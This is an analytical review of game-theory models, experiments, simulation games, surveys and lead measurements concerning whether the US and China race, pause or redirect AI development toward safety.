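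Now suppose the alternative to racing is redirecting, where a state keeps developing AI but puts more of its effort into safety. The probability of catastrophe is 20 percent if both states race, 15 percent if one redirects and 10 percent if both do. If there is no catastrophe, one state wins. States that make the same choice are equally likely to win, and a redirecting state that faces a racer wins with probability $w$.

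| | Rival redirects | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect | $1.5$ | $8.5w - 4.5$ |
| Race | $4 - 8.5w$ | $-2$ |

Whether its rival races or redirects, a state does better by redirecting when $w$ is above $2.5/8.5$, or about 29 percent. Both states then redirect out of self-interest, without needing a treaty, inspections or trust. Below that threshold, both race and receive a payoff of −2, although each would receive 1.5 if both redirected.

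The outcome therefore depends mainly on how much speed a state loses by making its AI safer. An evenly matched state starts with a 50 percent chance of winning and can let that chance fall to 29 percent. The delay this allows depends on how much a lead improves the odds of winning. In Gan's model of labs, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5, and at that rate a redirecting state could fall about eleven months behind. If even a small lead settled the contest, the state couldn't delay at all.

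The safety gained matters just as much. If each state reduced risk by one percentage point instead of five by redirecting, $w$ would have to stay above 46 percent, and the longest acceptable delay would shrink to about two months.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when a state gains by pausing work on superintelligence. They assume that a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, while a state that pauses makes its AI completely safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage, and $C$ is the harm from a catastrophe. The more capable state usually wins, and the weaker state's chance of winning depends on $\sigma$, which the paper calls technological uncertainty. A state that races while its rival pauses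 gains the equivalent of 0.15 units of capability.

Let $L$ be a state's probability of losing when both make the same choice. Its best reply to a pause is to pause if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1 - e^{-0.15/\sigma}\right)L - 1$$

and its best reply to a race is to pause if

$$C \ge \frac{0.85\,W}{0.15}\left(e^{0.15/\sigma} - 1\right)L - 1$$

For two evenly matched states, these formulas give the following ranges of $C$:

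| Winner's advantage $W$ | Uncertainty $\sigma$ | Both race | Stag hunt | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

A smaller prize and a less predictable contest both favour pausing, while a gap in capability makes a mutual pause harder to reach. With $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the follower answers a pause with a pause only if $C$ is at least 1.6 when the states are level, 3.6 when the leader is 0.2 units ahead and about 4.2 when the gap is very wide. If the leader is 0.2 units ahead and a catastrophe is three times as bad as victory is good, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, but the follower races because it sees its only chance to overtake. For both to pause in this case, the follower has to fear catastrophe more than the leader does,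 because it has more to gain by cutting corners.

When both states "pause" in these equations, one of them still wins and collects the full prize, so a pause is not quite a halt. A state that pauses while an equally capable rival races wins 18 percent of the time at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 32 percent at $\sigma = 0.2$. The results therefore apply at least as well to slow, very careful development as to a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues say they left out a third option, continuing with more safety work, and expect it to be rational only in very specific circumstances. The example above suggests that those circumstances could be fairly broad if safety work slows development only a little.

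They also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious harm. Their evidence includes more than 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a pause, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 safety summit. But governments probably keep racing because they doubt the 15 percent risk, since human extinction would surely count as more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. At a 5 percent risk the threshold rises only to 2.9, partly because the model ties risk to speed, so a state that accepts a third of the risk gains only a third of the advantage. The model can't represent a government that believes it can go much faster at almost no risk.

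*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a situation closer to redirecting the race than halting it. In this model, one of two countries is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and each chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The same switch from a dilemma to a stag hunt therefore occurs even when nobody can stop AGI and states choose only how carefully to build it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also concludes that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

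### Racing on the racers' own premises

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions usually used to justify racing but argues that they count against it. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Such an advantage would require a very sudden jump in capability, since rivals could match gradual progress, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence.

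If all that is true, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds, by hacking or bombing data centres and chip plants. A racing state avoids this danger only if its rival doesn't grasp what is at stake, never learns of the project or thinks it can win the race itself. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own maker if it escaped control, and control is hardest when capability jumps suddenly. Even if the system stays under control, whoever commands it might become too powerful at home for democratic checks to restrain.

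In the invented example, the risk of war adds to $p$. A 6 percent chance of losing control and an independent 5 percent chance of an equally damaging war combine to 10.7 percent, just enough to turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman likewise conclude that states face a trust dilemma (another name for a stag hunt) and could escape it by verifying each other's restraint.

Redirecting the race toward alignment addresses only the risk of losing control of AI. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed the US government would probably frighten the Chinese government more than an unreliable one, and it would do nothing to disperse power within the United States. Katzke and Futerman also say that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, so it could halt work on superintelligence and still compete in everything else. This would require inspectors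 to distinguish superintelligence projects from ordinary AI development. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be easy, but it looks harder now that labs use AI coding agents to help build new models and sell similar agents to businesses.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats war as a less certain outcome of a race. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. That could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The paper also offers more support for redirecting AI development. Better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so limits on capability might not last. It may be more feasible to channel development, for instance toward systems that favour defenders over attackers,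 though more research is needed on whether anyone can shift that balance.

The paper adds that no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so even a country acting alone has reason to give away its alignment methods. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country should race first and turn to safety later, because it could then use part of a large lead to work on safety. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a leader pauses more readily than a follower, which partly supports him. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that he assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would care enough about safety to use the lead for it.

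Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that a narrower lead is a reason to race less. They imagine a ten-mile footrace whose winner gets $50 million and whose loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might sensibly race an opponent who starts at the beginning, but two runners on the same starting line should agree to cancel the race. They also argue that in races with momentum, where each further step ahead is worth more than the last, evenly matched rivals gain little from their first investments because each side can match the other's.

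Goldstein and Salib explain why close rivals should both want an agreement. This is compatible with the finding, from both Roussel and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues, that competitors are most likely to both cut corners when they are close, because those models show why each rival would be tempted to break the agreement. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint US-Chinese lab that would stay at the frontier, with both governments sharing control and tax revenue. This would redirect the race more than slow it, since the lab would have to keep ahead of everyone else.

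### Whether "race" is the right word

Some critics think the word "race" misleads governments. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, say that a race is a contest for something both sides can reach but only one can enjoy. An AI model doesn't fit this definition because many people can use it at once, as they do with DeepSeek's models, although its owner can shut others out, as OpenAI did when it blocked Chinese users. They conclude that AI competition resembles a stag hunt, in which the countries gain by trading and by working together to prevent dangerous mistakes.

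That is a fair description of commercial AI. It fits military advantage badly, because one side can have an advantage only if the other lacks it. The type of good also does not determine which game the states are playing. In the invented example, raising $p$ from 5 to 20 percent produces a stag hunt without changing who can use the technology.

Others doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little of the secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-associated actors constructed almost all of the narrative of such a race, and it attributes much of the lobbying to the technology industry. It also notes that the US government has loosened its restrictions on chip sales to China, which it would be unlikely to do if it were determined to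 win.

Some evidence points the other way. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan isn't a state's, but American officials may not draw that distinction. The choice of word matters most if the game is a stag hunt, because each country's best move then depends on what it believes about the other. If Washington speeds up because it wrongly believes China is racing, it gives China a reason to race.

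### How long an agreement can last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the takeoff model of labs to a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research, at speed $a$, and through diffusion, meaning that it learns the leader's methods. Diffusion closes a fraction $\delta$ of the gap $G$ each month. If the leader stops and $a$ stays constant, the follower catches up in

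$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. This is longer than the original lead, because diffusion fades as the follower runs out of things to copy. Gan takes a catch-up time of 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgment and infers that diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share.

A country can therefore hold back alone, but not by much. The 0.06 percent research share that was best for labs as a group would let the foreign follower overtake the leader in about 13.6 months. The table gives Gan's probabilities of a catastrophe anywhere in the world when the leader acts and the follower races. The first column of results assumes that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other. The second assumes that both continue to the end.

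| Leader's policy | First finisher ends the danger | Both continue |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| 25% safety share, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 2.5% research share | 57% | 83% |
| 5% research share and 25% safety share | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Older models used for research | 87% | 97% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

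Taking the safety share from customers almost entirely redirects the race rather than halting it, since the leader keeps racing and loses none of its lead. In the first column, it does as well as limiting research to a 2.5 percent share, the best fixed limit with normal safety spending. But it achieves almost nothing if the follower continues after the leader finishes.

Making researchers use older AI models resembles Amodei's proposed waiting period. In this formal model, the restriction lowers the risk from the leader's own AI but raises the global risk, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when a follower that catches up would have highly dangerous systems.

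Sharing safety knowledge helps mainly when the leader also slows down. Suppose both countries continue to the end and the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. If the leader races, sharing lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. If the leader instead devotes 7.7 percent of its compute to research and 25 percent to safety, sharing lowers the risk from 90 to 35 percent.

Mutual restraint avoids the exposure because the gap stays the same while both countries learn about safety. Gan chooses payoffs that make the agreement a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if nobody responds in time, and a country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than racing, of which 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower development costs.

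The two countries can use that gain to fund monitoring. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches $(3.2 - 2.5)/(3.2 - 1.0)$, or 32 percent. This threshold is encouragingly low, but at that level a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

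Growing compute makes the agreement harder to sustain. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme launched later would run faster. Even if nobody cheats, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors therefore need to find violations sooner, which makes monitoring more expensive. When the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains.

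In the main example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. By comparison, the pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would last five years. In this model, freezing the stock of chips would stop breakout times from shrinking, since only growing compute makes a later breakout faster.

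Agreements are hardest to keep between close rivals. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly to allow any agreement at the original monitoring cost. So near-parity makes Goldstein and Salib's truce attractive but also harder to keep.

Redirecting the race can prolong the agreement. In Gan's model, the agreement's limit moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5 if both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it. This is because Gan assumes that only countries that comply benefit from the research, so it doesn't make cheating safer. In practice, a country that cheated would keep what it had already learned, so the extension might be shorter.

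### One actor, a known risk and a decisive prize

All these models treat a state as one actor that weighs the whole gain against the whole loss. Roussel and colleagues concede that American presidents face elections every four years and that short-term politics can override the national interest. In the invented example, an official who counts a catastrophe as −10 instead of −30, perhaps because it would come after leaving office, would hold back only if $p$ were above 20 percent. Governments also have to control their labs, but Gan does not model how labs and governments respond to each other.

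The models also need a value for $p$. Rivals may disagree about it, and one optimistic government is enough to prevent restraint. Suppose one state thinks the risk is 5 percent and the other thinks it is 20 percent. The first state expects to gain by racing alone, so it races. The second, knowing this, races too.

More danger does not always make an agreement easier. When Gan replaces the chosen payoffs with ones based on the takeoff scenario, in which racing carries an 80 percent risk, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, restarting would be so dangerous that a country would rather let a cheater get ahead, so its threat to restart isn't believable. If a full-speed takeoff carries only a 25 percent risk, cooperation is worth less and the agreement lasts just a few days.

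Winning may be less decisive than it is in the models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to erode any lead. A smaller gap between winning and losing would strengthen the case for redirecting. If winning in the invented example were worth 8 and losing 4, instead of 10 and 0, redirecting would be the better choice even for a state that was certain to lose.

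Whether a pause agreement needs monitoring depends partly on what counts as winning. If the follower in Gan's model cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing, the follower gets ahead, but the leader still reaches the end of the takeoff first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. In that case, the agreement needs monitoring only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to coerce its rival.

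## Experiments and surveys

The formal models assume that competitors weigh the danger against the prize. Researchers can test this assumption by having people compete for money, but few have tried it with a race in which going faster reduces safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid pairs of strangers to play rival technology companies in an online game.

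### A race between two strangers

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

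Only players who won or tied the race risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in it. A player's risk was the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Some dropped out or failed comprehension tests, leaving 338 in the main analysis, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. Of the participants, 44 percent were South African and 11 percent were Polish.

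Before collecting data, the two researchers publicly registered their prediction that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also predicted that willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often people played Unsafe. Neither prediction held. The two groups played Unsafe almost equally often, and choices in the gambling task did not help predict choices in the race.

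Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group afterwards. According to the test statistics, its members played Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation, although a figure caption in the paper gives the opposite result. The three groups took part on different dates between June 2024 and July 2025, so part of this difference may come from who happened to sign up.

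The scoring rules may explain this result, rather than a general failure of penalties. The table shows a player's expected points under those rules in a race of exactly nine rounds.

| Player | Rival | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
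| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

For players who never vary their choice, the 60 and 90 percent versions are stag hunts. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always plays Safe wins the whole prize, at a risk of only 6.7 percent in the 60 percent group and 10 percent in the 90 percent group. The higher maximum risk mainly penalized players who always chose Unsafe and barely affected the single Unsafe choice that decides the race. If that single choice had carried the full 60 percent risk, it would have been worth 44 points, less than the 59 from staying Safe. That penalty might have changed how people played.

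### Rivals' choices and falling behind

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at how people's choices depended on the race so far. The clearest pattern was imitation. When the race was level and a player had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. Being behind seemed to matter too. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of playing Unsafe next by about a third. People who opened with Unsafe also tended to play it more later.

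Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation rather than focus on the risk to each competitor. They suggest transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to give developers less reason to match a rival's unsafe move. On this view, a common rule has an advantage over a fine because it can prevent the first unsafe move that others would copy.

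The experiment did not test that advice, because every group had one rival and the same prize, and only the maximum risk varied. A direct test would need to make losing less bad for some groups, for example by giving the runner-up 40 points.

The patterns are also weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Researchers who choose what to test after seeing the data can try many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. The effect of falling behind, which the paper's title mentions, is especially fragile. It just passes the usual threshold for significance when the analysis includes each player's first choice (p = 0.048), but not when that choice is left out (p = 0.113). It also changes direction after a player's own Unsafe choice, when being further ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play.

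The evidence for imitation is stronger, but some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start, in which case both players would often choose Unsafe without copying each other. In the registered analysis, which allows for such differences between pairs, the odds of choosing Unsafe are only about 1.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice, just short of statistical significance. That figure may be too low, since two players who provoke each other for nine rounds also look like a pair that was reckless from the start.

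Even if people who fall behind do play Unsafe more, fear may not be the reason. Suppose a rival plays Unsafe in every round and a player loses half a step by opening with Safe. By playing Unsafe in the other eight rounds, the player stays half a step behind and earns about 17 points instead of 5. Setbacks in this game happen only to players who win or tie, so a player who is going to lose anyway risks no setback by playing Unsafe, whereas a real lab in second place could still have one.

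A setback in the game hurt only the player whose risk-taking caused it, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI would also hurt people who had taken no risk. If the players had shared the harm, they might have taken more risks because the other would bear part of it. But a player who was behind would then have had something to lose, and both would have had a reason to discourage the other from taking risks. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

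Players also could not redirect the race without slowing down, because the only safe option cut their speed by a third. The game therefore tests what people do when safety slows them down. The results are not entirely bleak, since people chose Safe 44 percent of the time over the first five rounds, although Unsafe paid more in every round.

### Language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han also took part in a companion study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026). The study compared how 340 people and seven language models played the first five rounds of the two-player game, with each model playing against a copy of itself.

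| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Several models responded to the penalty much more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 72 percent of the time at 60 percent, and 54 percent of the time at 90 percent. After the first round, Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at low risk and almost never at high risk. GPT-5-nano hardly reacted, choosing Unsafe between 12 and 15 percent of the time at every risk level.

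People also varied more. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two, both of which began with mutual Safe choices. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people's average rate of unsafe choices, but about half of its races fitted none of the patterns, so a model can have a similar average without playing the way people do.

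In a separate test, Pham and colleagues told models how willing their company's executive was to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. But among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, an older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. It never played Unsafe when the prompt described a technology race, but did so in up to about a third of its choices when the same rules came with a different story. The seven newer models may well understand more, but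 a plausible series of moves is poor evidence of strategy if changing the story can alter it.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. The models of Armstrong and of Bueno de Mesquita would mostly predict more risk-taking as the number of players grows. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither rate rose steadily, but adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these figures neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

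These results reveal little about how real labs behave. A lab's choices depend on executives, investors and staff who disagree with one another, and a prompted model can't substitute for them. The results would matter more if labs or governments began asking AI systems for strategic advice. Two models could then recommend opposite policies in the same race, and adding a sentence about the client's boldness to the prompt could reverse either recommendation.

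### Simulation games with experts

Officials and AI specialists know far more about the stakes than paid volunteers do, and several organisations have put them through simulated crises. RAND, an American research organisation, runs two-hour exercises for policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Rich Girven of RAND says his team held 52 of these exercises over about a year, using nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours. That averages roughly 13 players per exercise.

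*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players advise the US president, and someone acting as National Security Advisor leads the discussion. First they learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

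Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage called for more aggressive action. The government would have had to bypass its usual procedures to act as quickly as they wanted.

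Both sides argued mainly about America's position relative to China, which leaves little room for changing what American labs build. When the players discussed what was holding the companies back, they often recommended more capital and looser energy rules, and some looked for ways to give labs access to sensitive or even classified data. All of these measures would speed up development. Yet the players also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims for itself, including the company's claim to have reached AGI. A government that wanted to steer AI development would need the same ability, because it can't favour safer systems if it has to take a developer's word for which ones are safe.

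The scenario assumes that China is already racing when the game begins. The players advise only one government, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would answer an offer of restraint. But Predd and colleagues can show that people given the same alarming news do not all want to race. If officials disagree in the same way, the decision could depend heavily on which of them take part in it.

Another game, Intelligence Rising, takes players through possible futures for AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. The paper reports that races made the simulated world less stable and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing the risk of catastrophe. It also reports that players found it hard to reconcile the interests of companies with those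 of countries. Formal models tend to leave out this difficulty when they treat a country as one actor.

Experienced facilitators drew these lessons from watching play, and the games had no comparison group. A simulation's rules also affect which strategies succeed. If the designers believe that an uncontrolled race leads to disaster, players who race will tend to meet disaster, and cooperation will look like the solution. The account by Gruetzemacher and colleagues is therefore more useful for showing how cooperation breaks down than for estimating how often it would prevent disaster.

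### What Americans and Chinese want done

Elected governments also have to consider voters, and even Beijing has reason to care what its citizens will accept. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, reports a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Respondents in China, Britain and the United States were the most supportive of regulating AI. Support was also higher among people who saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it. Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference, so AI regulation may be less partisan than most subjects in American politics.

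The survey also included an experiment that varied the features of possible regulations. American, Chinese, German and British respondents all preferred government authority to company authority. This preference is in tension with voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to appear critical of their government, so the Chinese result deserves more caution than the American one.

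Support for regulation does not imply support for a halt. Someone who wants the government to regulate AI might want it to ban large models, delay them, require more safety research or fund medical uses. Fear of AI does not imply support for a halt either. The American poll that Roussel and colleagues cite and the surveys of AI researchers that Gan mentions show how dangerous respondents think AI is, but those results don't show what respondents want done about it.

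*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) comes closer, because its questionnaire separates slowing AI from banning it. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Of the three statements about slowing AI, one supports public campaigns to slow its development, another reads "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and the third opposes such regulation, so the researchers reverse its score before averaging. Three other statements concern bans on AGI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train such systems, and on developing sentience in robots or AI.

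The averages can hide how people feel about each ban. Someone who strongly supports the first two bans but strongly opposes the ban on sentience would score 7, 7 and 1, for an average of 5. That looks like mild support for banning advanced AI, even though the person strongly supports both bans that would restrict the race.

Some of the wording also leaves open whether other countries would have to comply. The statements about data centres and sentience specify a global ban, but the one about smarter-than-human AI and those about slowing down don't. An American who agrees with regulation that slows AI could be imagining a treaty with China or a law that binds only American companies, and those two policies have very different results in the models of competition between states.

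None of the six statements mentions China, either. To find out how much rivalry matters, a survey could divide respondents at random into three groups. One would read that America alone would slow down, another that China had agreed to do the same, and the last would read nothing about other countries. The RAND games give some reason to expect less support for slowing down in the first group. The race experiment suggests that support could be higher in the second, since people were more likely to play Safe when their rival had just done so. A poll that mentions China only as a threat would miss that possibility. To measure support for redirecting, the survey would also have to offer safer AI at the same speed as an alternative to slower AI.

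Military AI is a harder test of whether the public would steer development away from dangerous uses. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and human control. People who saw AI as beneficial were substantially more supportive of these uses. To the researchers' surprise, so were people who saw greater risks in AI. Perhaps some of them think their own country needs a technology that dangerous. If so, warnings about AI could increase support for military projects as well as for regulation.

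## Measurements of the American lead and of what slowing would cost

How much an American slowdown would help China depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the American lead (the time Chinese developers take to match the best American models) limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. He argued that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow by more than that. He also hoped that slowing could provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Most measurements put the lead at well under a year, so either much of that extra time would have to come from an agreement with China or his limit is too strict.

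The limit applies to the total delay. If Chinese labs kept their pace, a seven-month lead would last 14 months if American labs slowed to half their pace, and 28 months if they slowed to three quarters.

### How long the lead is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

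Individual scores are fairly uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 when it came out in December 2025, a score OpenAI's o3 had passed in April, about seven and a half months earlier. But the DeepSeek model's uncertainty range is 141.0 to 147.2. The gap would be about five months at the top of that range and ten or more at the bottom.

Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead. American labs often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead to account for this delay, based on its author's personal estimate.

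Public benchmarks may also overstate Chinese models' abilities. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. He thinks Chinese labs are training their models to the public tests, possibly without meaning to.

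Other measures suggest a smaller lead. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to MeriTalk's *US-China AI Model Gap Narrows as US Leads in Data Centers*. That figure is compatible with Epoch's, because a small difference in score can take months to make up, but the index also found that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, which conflicts with Epoch's estimate. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download, at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

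By late November, reports suggested that the gap was widening again. The US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and American labs had made their models harder to copy. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had postponed releases for lack of chips. On an index by the research firm Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, although the firm had recently changed its method. The article also gives a figure of nine months for the gap, but this is an estimate of what could happen if the obstacles to copying hold. The measured gap it cites is six to seven months, from Epoch's comparison of GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5.

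All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as today's Chinese ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes this from how long Chinese labs will need to match today's American models. Amodei's limit depends on that catch-up time, which nobody can measure in advance. If Chinese labs moved one and a half times as fast as American labs had, they would cover seven months of American progress in less than five.

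### Why the lead is not thirteen months

A ChinaTalk article on what Chinese labs would do if American labs slowed down takes its central numbers from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the same figures. According to IFP, the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, from the few experiments available, that distillation reduces the lead by 6.5 months. The remaining lead of 6.5 months is close to the one Epoch measures.

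A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about 3.25 months. 80,000 Hours uses the same rate when it compares distillation to having four times as many chips, since two doublings correspond to 6.5 months.

There is direct evidence that distillation works. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from a stronger model. The article also reports that Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages that five Chinese firms had collected from its models in five months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

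ChinaTalk suggests that the total benefit of following is probably larger than 6.5 months. It calls this benefit "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. A lab that waits a few months can buy the same training tasks and datasets for perhaps a tenth of the price, and can read about techniques that others have already tested.

### If American labs limit their compute

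Amodei's limit assumes that Chinese labs would keep their pace if American labs slowed down. If the Chinese labs depend on American models, they would slow down too. The table applies the rate of 3.25 months per doubling to a lasting cut in American compute, assuming first that Chinese models arrive when they would have without the cut, and then that copying always closes half the gap that compute alone would produce. All figures are in months.

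| American compute kept | Delay to American labs | Lead if Chinese labs keep their pace | Lead if copying closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| A quarter | 6.5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| A tenth | 10.8 | China ahead by 4.3 | 1.1 |

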